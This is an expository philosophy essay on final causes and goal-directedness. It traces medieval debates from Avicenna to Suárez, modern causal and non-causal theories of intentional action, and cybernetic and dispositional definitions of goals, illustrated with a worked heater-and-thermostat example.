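Pasnau argues that Avicenna and Aquinas both thought the goal itself is a cause, not just the idea of it. Elsewhere Aquinas said that the end is a cause, even though it works only through someone's thought of it. Avicenna believed that the form of a thing can exist both in the world and in a mind, so someone planning a meeting has the meeting itself in mind and not just a picture of it. Without that belief, his answer is hard to tell apart from the view that only the idea is a cause. The historian Anneliese Maier read Avicenna as saying that the idea is the cause, and Pasnau admits that both readings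 rest on one text in translation.

John Duns Scotus, writing around 1300, faced a dilemma. If an end already exists, there is nothing left to achieve, but if it does not exist, it cannot cause anything. Scotus answered that the end does not exist in the outside world, so it is still to be achieved, but that it has "objective existence" in the agent's thoughts. A rose has objective existence in this sense when it is the object of someone's thought, which is nearly the opposite of what the phrase suggests today. Scotus counted this as real existence, and so as enough for the end to be a cause.

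William of Ockham argued that the goal is not in the mind. A person who walks for the sake of health wants to be healthy, not to have health as it exists in the soul. Ockham concluded that the final cause is the external thing, even if it does not exist yet and never will. He held that something that does not exist can still be a cause, because people can love and desire it, and that is how a final cause works.

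Pasnau finds this more plausible than it sounds, since if we can fear and desire the future, it may also be able to move us. But a state of mind need not be caused by the thing it is about. Someone who mistakes a coil of rope for a snake is afraid of a snake, yet the rope caused the fear and there was no snake. Ockham was right about what we desire, but it does not follow that the thing we desire makes us act.

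### Buridan's doctor

John Buridan, who taught in Paris, attacked the whole approach within a decade of Ockham's defence. He assumed that an effect must depend on its cause. When a doctor wants to heal Socrates, the doctor's intention does not depend on Socrates' future health, since that health does not exist and Socrates may be incurable. Buridan concluded that the future health is not a cause of the treatment.

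Buridan knew that his view goes against the way everyone talks. An old woman asked why she is going to church will say that it is for the sake of hearing mass. Buridan advised understanding this as "I intend or want to hear mass". He thus openly adopted the concessive approach, on which the desire is the cause and talk of the mass as a cause is shorthand.

Buridan allowed final causes other than God, although he is often said to have denied them. He distinguished the one for whose sake a person acts from the result the person is trying to bring about. A man who builds a house for himself can be a final cause of its construction because he already exists, but the house cannot be one because it does not exist yet. God also exists already, and Buridan held that everything happens for God's sake.

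Åkerlund (2023), in *Models of Finality*, notices a gap in this. A doctor might set out to heal a patient who does not exist. The doctor would pack the same bag and make the same journey, but no patient could serve as the final cause. It seems the doctor's idea of the patient would have to fill that role, just as the desire for health replaced health.

### Suárez's "metaphorical motion"

The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez tried to defend the view that the end itself is a cause. According to Schmid (2022), in *Francisco Suárez on Causation*, Suárez thought that anything can be a final cause if someone takes it to be good. Even the Holy Grail can be one, provided somebody believes it exists and thinks it worth finding.

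An end of this kind works by attracting the will, which Suárez called a *metaphorical motion*. The phrase goes back to Aristotle's remark that health is active only metaphorically. Suárez's *Disputationes Metaphysicae* (1597) raises the obvious objection that a merely metaphorical motion is not real, and so cannot amount to real causation.

Suárez replied that the act of willing is a single real event with two causes. It is efficient causation insofar as it comes from the will, and final causation insofar as it comes from the end that attracts the will. So the attraction does not have to happen first. Capriati (2025), in *Motio Metaphorica*, describes the end as drawing the will while the will moves itself, and Richardson (2025), in *Suárez on the Influx or Causality of the Final Cause*, argues that the end's causality is part of the action and simultaneous with efficient causality. *Suárez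 on the Will as a Two-Way Power* (2026) gives one reason why the attraction does not come before the act of will: it would then have to take place in the object, which would change every time it attracted someone.

For Suárez, chocolate can attract you even when there is none in the house, as long as you think of it as good. *Suárez on the Will as a Two-Way Power* defends him by separating the act of thinking from its content, meaning what the thought is about. The content attracts, and it shares its goodness with real chocolate. This distinguishes his view from the concessive approach, in which the thought alone is the cause. Suárez's *De fine hominis*, which Sydney Penner translated in 2011, makes a similar point about health. We must think of health to want it, much as a fire must be near something to burn it, but health is what attracts us, and we are not satisfied until we have it. Sometimes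 the thought is part of the goal, as when a person looking at a rose wants only to go on contemplating it, not to own it.

This theory has trouble explaining mistakes, because if goodness attracts the will, it is unclear what attracts someone to a thing that is not good. Suárez's example is a thief who steals to give to the poor. Suárez said that the real goodness of mercy attracts the thief, although stealing is not a good way to show mercy. That works for this thief, but a person can also drink poison believing it is medicine, and the poison has no such goodness. Suárez would have to say that the goodness of health attracts the drinker, who, like the thief, will not achieve the good that attracts them.

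Scholars still disagree about whether Suárez kept final causes or explained them away. Schmid reports that some read the theory as eliminating them and others as reducing them to efficient causes. This is difficult to settle partly because the two sides have become similar. If it makes no difference whether the chocolate exists, it is unclear what we add by saying that the chocolate itself attracts us. But Buridan has to say that a thought of health, not just any thought, caused the doctor to act, since a thought of dinner would have led the doctor to do something else. Both sides therefore need a thought's content to affect what the thought causes.

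### Arrows, swallows and other things without minds

If a goal can be a cause only by being thought of, a thing that cannot think must either get its goal from another mind or have none. Aquinas held that natural things without reason tend towards their goals because God gave them that inclination, just as an arrow flies to a target because an archer aims it.

This is also the basis of Aquinas's Fifth Way, the last of his five arguments for the existence of God. As *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way* sets it out, the argument begins with things that lack intelligence but always or usually act in the same way, so as to obtain what is best. Since this is no accident, they must be acting for an end, and so something with knowledge and intelligence must be guiding them. The last step requires the assumption that only a mind can direct a thing to an end. Someone who agrees with Aristotle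 that a thing's own nature can do this can accept the earlier steps and reject the conclusion.

Ockham believed as a matter of faith that all of nature has ends, but denied that anyone could prove it. Fire always does the same thing in the same conditions, so there is no need to ask what purpose its heating serves. A person in the same circumstances might do one thing or another, depending on what they want. Ockham therefore thought that we have proof of ends only where there is free choice, though he was also willing to attribute ends to animals because their appetites change. But this argument assumes that earlier conditions do not determine what people do. If they do, then by Ockham's standard we have no more proof that people act for ends than that fire does.

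Buridan thought that a swallow that mates, builds a nest and lays eggs knows no more about its future chicks than a tree knows about its future fruit. The chicks depend on the nest-building, not the other way round. He thought that the swallow's own nature, the heavenly bodies at certain times of year, and God together make it build. He allowed us to keep saying that swallows build nests for their young because the true explanation is so hard to find.

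Åkerlund uses two distinctions to sort out these positions. The first is between *intentionalist* views, on which there are no ends without a rational agent who intends them, and *non-intentionalist* views, on which there can be. The second is between two accounts of change. On one, cold water that becomes hot was potentially hot all along, and heating made this potential actual. On the other, only what exists counts, and the coldness has gone out of existence and heat has replaced it.

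| | Change makes a potential actual | Change replaces one thing with another |
|---|---|---|
| **Ends need a mind** | Averroes | Buridan |
| **Ends do not need a mind** | Aristotle | No ends at all (perhaps the ancient Epicureans) |

The two distinctions are connected. If potentials are real, a seed can already be on its way to becoming a plant without anyone intending it to. If they are not, the future plant does not yet exist in any form, and the easiest way to include it in the explanation is through a mind that thinks of it. Averroes, a twelfth-century philosopher from Córdoba, accepted both real potentials and a God who intends the ends of things. His view therefore gives two explanations for the same behaviour, which raises the question of how they fit together.

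The bottom right cell of the table may be too pessimistic, since explanations by past successes, like Larry Wright's, need neither minds nor real potentials. They do not involve genuine final causation by Avicenna's standard, because nobody had the goal in mind. But it is not obvious why that standard should decide the question.

### Beliefs and desires as causes

Most recent philosophers of action have left God out and kept something like Buridan's account of the old woman. The best-known version is in Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). For Davidson, someone acts for a reason when three things are true:

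- The person wants, or in some other way favours, doing something of a certain kind.
- The person believes that this action is of that kind.
- The want and the belief together cause the action.

The person who goes to the dry tap wants a drink and believes that going to the kitchen is a way to get one. Together, this desire and belief cause the walk.

Davidson argued for the third condition because people can have reasons they do not act on. Suppose the person wants a drink and also wants to check the oven. Either desire would be a reason to go to the kitchen, but they might go only for the drink. In that case, Davidson held, the drink was their reason for going because the desire for a drink caused the walk and the desire to check the oven did not.

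Many versions of the theory give this role to an intention. *Disjunctivism about Intending*, which argues for a different view, describes the usual view that when someone waves to a friend, an intention or desire to wave causes the arm to move. On this view, a spasm might move the arm in the same way, but its causes would be merely physical.

Not every intentional act involves a movement. Huoranszki (2023), in *Intentional Actions and Final Causes*, gives the example of Socrates, who chose to stay in Athens after his trial when he could have escaped. This is a problem only for a crude version of the theory in which intentions can only cause movements, because an intention can also keep someone where they are.

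### The climber's nerves

Davidson himself raised a harder problem in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands shake, the rope slips and the other man falls.

The climber had a desire and a belief that favoured letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. The causes were of the right kind and produced the right movement, but by the wrong route. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Davidson despaired of saying exactly what the right route is. According to Huoranszki, Davidson later held that we need more than the ideas of an event, a cause and an intention to explain what makes an action intentional.

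One natural repair is to require an intention, which the climber lacks because he never decided to let go. But suppose he does decide to let go in a moment, and the horror of having decided makes his hands shake at once, so that he loses his grip. He then has an intention to let go, but he still does not let go intentionally.

Myles Brand and Alfred Mele have each proposed that the intention must cause the action directly, without an intermediate step such as nervousness. This handles both versions of the climber example. However, an intention always moves a hand through intermediate steps, since signals have to travel along nerves to the muscles. The proposal must explain why these steps are allowed and trembling is not. Calling the nerves the normal means of carrying out intentions doesn't solve the problem, because "means" already implies a purpose.

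In 1979, Christopher Peacocke developed another approach, which requires the movement to be sensitive to what the person intends. In an ordinary case, if the climber had intended to open only one finger, only one finger would have opened. Trembling hands do not respond in this way. But suppose that a brain scientist reads a patient's intentions and stimulates the patient's nerves to produce exactly the movements intended. These movements are fully sensitive to the patient's intentions, but it is doubtful that they are the patient's actions. Peacocke excluded such cases by ruling out chains that pass through another person's intentions, but this looks more like an exception than an explanation of why the movements are not the patient's actions.

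Harry Frankfurt objected in 1978 that causal theories concentrate on what happens before an action and neglect the agent's control during it. *Disjunctivism about Intending* notes that causalists can reply that an *intention-in-action* guides the action for as long as it lasts. If the rope had snagged, a climber who meant to drop his companion would have worked it free, whereas hands that were only shaking would have kept shaking without adjusting to the snag.

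This is the most promising repair, but it changes the theory. Frankfurt gave the example of a driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction and so never touches the controls. The car is still under the driver's guidance, because the driver would step in if it began to swerve. If being ready to make corrections can count as guidance, then an action is directed at a goal partly because of what would happen if things went wrong, not only because of what caused it.

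A causal chain can also go wrong after the person has acted. In a case that Davidson credited to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally, and his victim died as he wished, but he did not kill him intentionally in the way a marksman would have. The usual fix is to require that events roughly follow the agent's plan. This is sensible, but plans are vague. If the bullet had killed the victim after glancing off a wall, it would be less clear whether the killing was intentional.

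Huoranszki argues that we cannot say what the right kind of causal chain is without mentioning ends. In an example of Aristotle's, a creditor goes to market, happens to meet a man who owes him money, and gets it back. He wanted the money and got it by going to the market, but he had gone there for another purpose. Similarly, you can buy a lottery ticket intentionally but not win intentionally, however much you want to win. Huoranszki holds that behaviour is intentional because it happens for the sake of an end, and that no list of earlier causes can replace this.

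The repairs give this argument some support, since "normal means", "guidance" and "plan" are all words for things that have purposes. But a causalist could answer it by describing guidance in terms of signals and corrections, without such words. The climber example does not settle whether this can be done, because that depends on how self-correcting systems work.

### Goals without causes

Non-causalists do not need to find the right kind of causal chain, because they do not claim that causes make behaviour goal-directed. Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* describes the version of this view in Scott Sehon's *Teleological Realism* (2005). If Joan goes to the kitchen for a glass of wine, we might say that she went because she wanted wine, which sounds like a cause. Sehon would rephrase this as "she went *in order to* satisfy her desire for wine".

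Two principles determine when such explanations apply. Given their circumstances, what they know, and their other states of mind, agents act in ways appropriate for achieving their goals, and they have goals that are of value. Sehon thinks cats meet this standard because we can understand what is valuable from a cat's point of view, such as being fed or let outside. In his view, wasps, plants, and heat-seeking missiles do not meet it. He thinks a causal explanation can replace the claim that they turn towards something in order to reach it.

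Sehon answers Davidson's question about the drink and the oven by asking what the person would have done in other circumstances. If they would still have gone to the kitchen when going there would have got them a drink but made it harder to check the oven, this suggests that they went for the drink.

This does not quite work, because the question sets the two aims against each other, and the answer may only show which one matters more to the person. Someone who cares more about the oven might still have gone for the drink this time. We could ask instead whether they would have gone if there had been nothing to drink, but perhaps they would then have taken the same walk for a different reason, to check the oven.

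A causalist will also ask what makes these claims about other circumstances true. If Joan would have gone to the cellar had the wine been there, presumably something about her now explains this, and it is hard to see why that would not also be a cause of what she does. Sehon treats it as a basic fact, with no further explanation, that people reliably follow the two principles. He admits that, other things being equal, a theory that could derive them from physical science would be better.

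Mele argues for causalism with a story about a man called Norm. Martians cut off Norm's control of his body and move it exactly as he plans to move it. His body climbs a ladder when he means to climb it, and would have gone elsewhere if he had meant it to. Norm's movements suit his goals, but he is not acting. Mele concludes that a person acts only if their own states of mind cause their movements in the right way. The story is a difficulty for Sehon, but it doesn't prove causalism. Norm's plans do cause his movements, through the Martians who read them, so a causalist still has to explain why this is the wrong way.

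Stoutland raises two different objections. The first is that we do not do everything as a means to something else. I wave back to a friend because my friend waved to me, not to bring about some future state. Saying that I was trying to greet my friend describes what I was doing, Stoutland argues, but does not explain why I did it. The second is that Sehon's idea of causes is too narrow. If a causal explanation has to rest on strict laws, then explanations of action are not causal, because no strict laws determine what people with certain desires will do. But some causal explanations may not rest on such laws.

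That position seems better than either extreme. It lets us say both that Joan's desire caused her to go and that it made sense for her to go. But it doesn't solve the problem of deviance, since the climber's desire also caused something it would have made sense for him to do.

### How can a thought be about what does not exist?

Any account that explains goals by thoughts must allow for thoughts about things that may never exist. This is puzzling because thinking about something looks like a relation to it, and a relation such as sitting on a chair requires the chair to exist. Yet a researcher can look for a cure even if there will never be one.

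Scotus's solution was objective existence, a kind of existence that the missing cure has in the mind. Ockham at first held a similar view, that a builder's mind contains a conceived castle matching the one to be built. Later he mocked this "little world of objective entities" and said that an act of thought can represent an external thing by itself. His later view is simpler and avoids the awkward result that the builder is thinking about a mental castle. But it does not explain what makes one act of thought about a castle and another about a bridge.

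Pasnau suggests that ends might be abstract. Buridan's doctor may be moved by the ideal of health rather than by Socrates' future recovery, and that ideal does not depend on whether Socrates gets better. This also helps explain general aims, as when a researcher looks for a cure to save lives without having any particular patient in mind. But the doctor wants Socrates to be well, not an abstract ideal that already exists. It is also no easier to see how an ideal outside space and time could move a doctor than how a future event could. Pasnau doubts that the advantages of this view justify believing in such ideals.

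A causalist can avoid these strange objects by saying that a brain state gets its content from its connections with other things. Perhaps a state counts as a desire for water because it tends to make a thirsty animal look for water, or because states like it helped the animal's ancestors find some. Neither explanation requires any water to exist in the future. But the first explains the content of a desire by a disposition, and the second by past successes. If either is right, an intention can explain why a walk has a goal, but something more basic explains why the intention has that goal. To keep intentions as the source of all goals, we would have to say that the content of thoughts has no deeper explanation, or find one that does not rely on what those thoughts do or have done.

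### Is an intention partly a disposition?

Suppose that on Monday evening you decide to take the eight o'clock train the next morning, and then go to sleep. While asleep, you still intend to take the train, even though you are not thinking about it. So an intention is not just a mental event, as picturing the train would be.

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are like plans and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. You can rationally want to take the train and also want to have breakfast with a friend at eight, even though you can't do both. But once you intend to take the train, you have a reason to turn down the breakfast. You also stop considering whether to drive and start working out when to leave the house. As *Disjunctivism about Intending* explains, an intention of this kind disposes you not to reconsider, gives you a fixed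 point for planning other things, and guides what you do when the time comes.

Most of these are tendencies. They show only in suitable conditions, and you can have them without ever taking the train. If the train does not run, your intention fails, much as a seed's disposition to grow fails when a mouse eats the seed. So on Bratman's account, being disposed to think and act in certain ways is a large part of having an intention.

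Plans do not seem to cover everything that people do on purpose. *Disjunctivism about Intending* uses an example of Bratman's, in which a ball suddenly flies past and you reach out and catch it. You catch it intentionally, but you have no time to plan, and if you miss you may not try anything else. Bratman suggested that you might be following a general policy of protecting yourself from flying objects. But people could hardly have such a policy the first time they catch one.

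Bratman also described a person playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target, and the player knows that the games are linked so that hitting both is impossible. Aiming at both can still be sensible, because it gives a better chance of hitting one. If the player hits the left-hand target, this is no accident. But if it is irrational to intend two things that you know you cannot do together, a rational player did not intend to hit each target. Bratman concluded that people can do something intentionally without having intended to do exactly that. *Disjunctivism about Intending* takes the case to show instead that inconsistent intentions are sometimes rational. On Bratman's reading, the player has a goal that they do not intend, so goals and intentions are not the same thing, even in people.

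Intentions may be more than dispositions. If you plan to catch a train and learn that it now leaves earlier, you will leave home earlier. A general tendency to end up on trains would not explain this, because what you do depends on what you believe and what you have decided. The intention account could therefore survive as the claim that only dispositions that work through a representation of the goal count as goal-directed. Huoranszki thinks that this leaves out too much, because spiders and bees act for ends and it is far-fetched to suppose that they must first represent those ends to themselves.

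## Goals as patterns of self-correcting behaviour

A bee flying home seems to have a goal, whether or not it thinks of the hive. Perhaps the goal shows in how it flies, since it turns back towards the hive if a gust blows it off course. On this kind of disposition account, behaviour has a goal when it corrects itself in the right way, and a machine's behaviour can meet that standard too.

### Purpose without a future cause

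During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between how things are and how they are meant to be. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) applied this idea to machines, animals and people.

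They looked at things from the outside. "Behaviour" meant any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and they left its inner structure aside. They then sorted behaviour by a series of questions:

- **Does the thing supply the energy?** If so, its behaviour is active. A stone that someone throws is passive, and so is a soaring bird.
- **Can we interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition?** If so, it is purposeful. In that condition, the thing stands in some definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.
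- **Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is going on?** If so, it involves feedback.
- **Does the behaviour anticipate?** An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, since the thrower has to foresee two paths.

A clock fails the test for purpose because its hands are not moving towards any final condition, even though clockmakers have a purpose in making it. A torpedo that seeks its target passes, and its purpose is supposed to be intrinsic to the machine, not only something its makers had in mind.

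The feedback has to be *negative*, meaning it works against the error. In an amplifier with positive feedback, some of the output returns and adds to the input. In a torpedo with negative feedback, the remaining error controls the steering, so a turn stops before it goes too far. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour of this kind. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before signals from the eye could reach the muscles and alter it. They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may need negative feedback, since some signal from the goal must guide it at some time. This fits a little awkwardly with the snake example, although the snake does have to see the frog before it strikes.

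None of this requires a cause in the future, because every turn the torpedo makes has an earlier cause. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had fallen into disrepute because people took it to involve causes that come after their effects, and that scientists had rejected the useful idea of purpose along with the bad idea about causes. But the phrase "signals from the goal" blurs the distinction between the ship and the goal of hitting it. The signals come from the ship, which already exists, and not from the hit, which has not happened yet.

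The 1943 definitions were loose, and Taylor (1950) criticized them in detail in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Under them, for example, an object that stands still counts as behaving if the things around it move. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that there seemed to be little in their paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object".

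The phrase "may be interpreted as" is the most troublesome in the paper, because with enough imagination we can interpret almost anything as directed to a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the phrase was vague. They defended it by arguing that purpose in voluntary action is a physiological fact. When we lift a glass of water to drink, we choose the purpose, and the particular muscle movements follow automatically. That may be right about people, but it gives us no way to decide whether a torpedo's behaviour is directed to a goal.

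### Plasticity and persistence

Later writers, mainly Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel in the 1950s and early 1960s, tried to say which patterns of behaviour justify talk of a goal. They relied on plasticity and persistence, which the rat shows when it finds its food from anywhere in the maze and gets round obstacles. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines persistence more exactly. Within a certain range of disturbances, a persistent system makes compensating changes that keep it on a path to the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

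We can observe both features directly. A falcon heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey does, and we can see this without knowing anything about the falcon's brain. We can also define both features without the word "goal" or any similar word, so they could explain what a goal is without circularity.

Nagel gave the most exact version, in *The Structure of Science* (1961). As Tugby sets it out, it has four steps:

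1. Take a system *S* in an environment *E*, and a state *G* that *S* is in or could be in.
2. List the parts of *S* that affect whether it is in *G*, and call them *A*, *B*, *C* and so on. Describe the condition of each with a state variable: *Ax*, *By*, *Cz*. Add a variable *Fw* for the environment if it matters too.
3. Call a change in one variable a *primary variation* if it would take *S* out of *G* were the other variables to stay the same.
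4. *S* is *directively organised* towards *G* if, when a primary variation occurs, other variables change so that *S* is still in *G* at some later time, or at least on its way there.

Nagel's main example was the blood of mammals, which is about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. If an animal drinks a lot, the rates of these two processes change and the blood's water content returns to about 90 per cent.

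The definition does not specify what mechanism makes the compensating changes. It also allows goal-directedness to come in degrees, since one system can cope with a wider range of primary variations than another. Nagel thought the definition showed that we could, in principle, do without talk of goals. When we say that the kidneys remove water in order to keep the blood at 90 per cent water, we describe a mechanism by emphasising its result, but we could equally emphasise the conditions that set it going.

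### A heater that stops short of its setting

A simple heater shows how the definition works, and also where it gets into difficulty. Suppose that each minute a room moves 5 per cent of the way to the outdoor temperature, while a heater with its dial at 20 °C adds half the gap between the room's temperature and 20. If *T* is the temperature of the room, then

new *T* = *T* + 0.05 × (outdoor temperature − *T*) + 0.5 × (20 − *T*).

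If it is 10 °C outdoors and the room starts at 10 °C, the temperature after each of the first four minutes is 15, 17.3, 18.3 and 18.7 °C. It levels off when the heater adds exactly as much as the room loses, which happens at

*T* = (10 + 0.05 × outdoor temperature) / 0.55.

The room settles at 19.1 °C when it is 10 °C outdoors and at 18.2 °C when it is 0 °C outdoors. The heater doesn't get the room to 20 °C in either case, because at 20 °C it would add no heat and the room would start to cool.

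Let *G* be the state in which the room is between 18 and 21 °C. A fall in the outdoor temperature from 10 to 0 °C is a primary variation. If the heater kept adding the same 0.45 degrees a minute, the room would cool to about 9 °C. Instead its output doubles and the room stays in *G*. The heater can keep the room in *G* at any steady outdoor temperature from −2 to 21 °C. A heater that added the whole gap each minute could do this down to −22 °C, so it would be more directively organised by Nagel's measure.

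But we chose the range from 18 to 21 °C ourselves, and the room's behaviour does not clearly show which temperature the heater is aiming at. It is not 19.1 °C, because the room returns to that temperature after someone briefly opens a window, but not when the weather changes. The room does not persistently return to 20 °C either, since it settles there only if it is 20 °C outside.

We might do better to look at the heater instead of the room. Whatever the weather, it responds to the gap between the room and 20 °C. On the 1943 definition, which mentions control by error, that makes 20 °C the goal. However, the same behaviour fits another description:

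0.5 × (20 − *T*) = 0.5 × (19.1 − *T*) + 0.45.

A heater that aimed at 19.1 °C and also added a constant 0.45 degrees a minute would behave the same at every temperature as one that aimed at 20 °C. The heater is idle at 20 °C, but this doesn't establish that 20 °C is its goal, because a system can be active at its goal. The kidneys, for example, keep removing water when the blood is at 90 per cent water.

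Engineers would readily say that the goal is 20 °C and that falling short of it is a defect. They can fix the defect by making the heater respond to the total of past gaps between the actual temperature and 20 °C, as well as to the present gap, so that its output keeps rising until the gap is gone. Their judgement seems right, but it depends on the dial or on what the engineers wanted, and can't be inferred from the temperatures alone.

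Biologists have had a similar dispute about flies. A fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turns with the stripes but never quite keeps up. One textbook explains that it can't keep up, because if the stripes stopped slipping across its eyes, it would have no signal to make it turn. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, replies that the slipping is the quantity the fly controls, not the error. On Yin's account, the fly compares the slipping with an internal reference value of zero somewhere in its brain, and Yin blames Wiener for spreading the mistaken idea that the comparison takes place outside the animal. The fly's goal is then a state it never quite reaches, like 20 °C in the heated room. A fly has no dial to read, so we have to infer the reference value from its behaviour.

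### The ball in the bowl

Some things pass the tests of plasticity and persistence even though hardly anyone thinks they have goals. A ball resting at the bottom of a bowl rolls back whichever way you push it, and a pendulum returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the *equilibrium problem*, because it arises for almost anything that settles into a stable state.

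Nagel answered that the variables in a goal-directed system must be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. In the bowl, the position of the ball fixes the force that pulls it back, so the two are not independent. The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines has weighted arms that swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If we disconnect this governor, however, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position, because no law of nature ties the two together without that connection.

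Bedau tries out several ways to make this condition precise and finds a counterexample to each:

- **At least two independent variables govern the system.** A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because its swing depends on gravity and also on the temperature, which changes the length of the band.
- **At least two independent forces restore the system.** A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath passes.
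- **The restoring forces are also coordinated.** This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it excludes the kidneys and muscles too, since each responds separately to the water in the blood.
- **The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces.** This excludes most real goal-directed systems, because they match one to the other.
- **The two are independent except where the system itself brings them into balance.** Nagel adopted this version in response to criticism, with the governor in mind. But if we smash the bowl, the ball no longer rolls back, so the bowl's structure helps to bring about the balance as well.

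Requiring the causes to be complicated or indirect does not help. Bedau describes a very complicated system that still has no goal. In it, a pendulum hangs from another pendulum in a chamber without gravity, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, with a rubber band that stretches according to the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

These examples are convincing against the independence condition, but less so against a requirement of negative feedback. The heater has a part that detects the temperature and another that uses fuel to change it. None of Bedau's pendulums measures its displacement and then drives itself back. Bedau says only, in a note, that versions of the theory based on internal structure face similar problems. But Taylor restated feedback as a thing's behaviour having effects that act back on it and oppose what it is doing. A ball might meet that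 definition, since rolling up the side produces the force that stops it. The 1943 requirement that behaviour be active helps to exclude the ball, which gets its energy from whoever pushed it.

A drawback of requiring feedback is that having a goal then depends on the mechanism that produces the behaviour, which Nagel's definition deliberately left open. We could build a motorised ball, with a sensor, that moved across a flat table exactly as an ordinary ball moves in a bowl. The motorised ball would have a goal and the ordinary ball would not.

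Another response is to accept that the ball has a goal, but only to a very low degree. Tugby thinks this view deserves to be taken seriously, and notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener seemed willing to count a magnetic compass as goal-directed. Nagel objected that nearly every process would then be goal-directed and the concept would be useless. But the concept could still be useful for comparing degrees, just as it is useful to know that rubber is very elastic even though nearly every solid is elastic to some degree. A better objection is that the proposed scale would rank a ball in a deep bowl above a ball in a shallow one, because it recovers from harder pushes, even though it doesn't seem any closer to having a goal.

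Bedau thinks the ball has no goal because its return to the bottom has no value for anyone, whereas a woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker. If an animal used a marble in a bowl-shaped organ to keep its balance, the marble would roll just as the ball does, but it would be part of a goal-directed system. Bedau says the benefit to the animal accounts for at least part of this difference. Merely placing the marble in a larger and more complex system would not be enough, since a solar system can be very complex and have no goals.

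This comparison does not isolate value, because the animal differs from the solar system in having feedback as well as interests. It uses the position of the marble to correct its posture, and nothing in the solar system does anything similar. To separate feedback from interests, we need a case of feedback without any benefit. Suppose that a storm in a scrapyard happened to throw together a machine that chased passing lorries, turning whenever they turned. The chasing would benefit nobody, and nobody would have intended it, but it would be natural to say that the machine was after the lorries.

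### Goals that a system never reaches

The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that nobody opens. The pawing seems clearly goal-directed. But if having a goal means reaching an outcome by various routes and despite disturbances, the pawing has no goal, because the dog never gets out. Tugby reports that Lowell Nissen called theories of this kind "trial and success" theories.

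Rosenblueth and colleagues described a failure in which a machine chasing a moving light corrects too strongly. It overshoots, turns back, overshoots by more, and finally misses. The same thing can happen in the heated room. Suppose we replace the heater with a unit that can also cool, and each minute it changes the temperature by 2.2 times the gap. With 10 °C outdoors and the room at 19 °C, the next four readings are 20.8, 18.6, 21.3 and 17.9 °C. The unit pushes the temperature towards 20 °C every time, but the swings keep getting larger.

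Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, have a similar problem. When they try to bring a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls this kind of feedback. The condition is called purpose tremor, and *The Things We Do* points out that the word "purpose" appears in the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* only as part of this term. These patients have the goal of drinking, even if they spill the water every time.

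If we stop requiring success, it is hard to say which goal a failed attempt had. In another of Scheffler's examples, a cat crouches in front of a hole and nothing comes out. It may be waiting for a mouse, but it would look the same if it were waiting for a bird. In Tugby's example, a baby cries at night and his parents sleep through it. He may have wanted milk, or a cuddle, or to play. If a goal is nothing more than a pattern of behaviour, and the behaviour fits several goals equally well, then there is no fact, known or unknown, about which of them the baby had.

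Sometimes the object of the search does not exist, as when scientists look for a chemical element that is not there. Then there are no alternative routes to the goal and no signals from it.

### What the dog would have done

The natural repair is to consider what would have happened in other circumstances. The dog did not get out, but it would have if the door had opened. Nagel sometimes wrote this way himself, saying that if the blood had contained more water, the kidneys or muscles would have acted differently.

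Suppose, however, that it is freezing outside. The door opens, the dog feels the cold, and it decides to stay in the cave. It is then false that the dog would have gone out if the door had opened, even though it was trying to get out until that moment. Tugby uses this case, which develops a worry of Nissen's, to show how hard it is to repair the definition. Adding "provided that the dog's goal does not change" would use the idea of a goal to explain what a goal is. Saying that the dog would leave "in ideal conditions" has a similar problem, because we would need to know what the dog was trying to do to decide which conditions are ideal.

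Philosophers had the same difficulties defining ordinary dispositions such as fragility. The obvious definition, that a thing is fragile if it would break when struck, has counterexamples. Tugby shows that each type of counterexample also arises for goals, and that critics of Braithwaite or Nagel had often published the goal version years earlier.

| What goes wrong | With a disposition | With a goal |
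|---|---|---|
| The test removes it | A wire is live, but a device cuts the power the moment anything touches it | A cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would distract it with salmon as soon as one appeared |
| Something outside blocks the result | A uranium pile is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods absorb the radiation | A bird of prey tries to kill, but confusing shadows make it miss |
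| The result occurs without it | A foam dish is not fragile, but the noise it makes when struck so annoys someone nearby that they tear it apart | A cat is waiting for a mouse, but it would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared |

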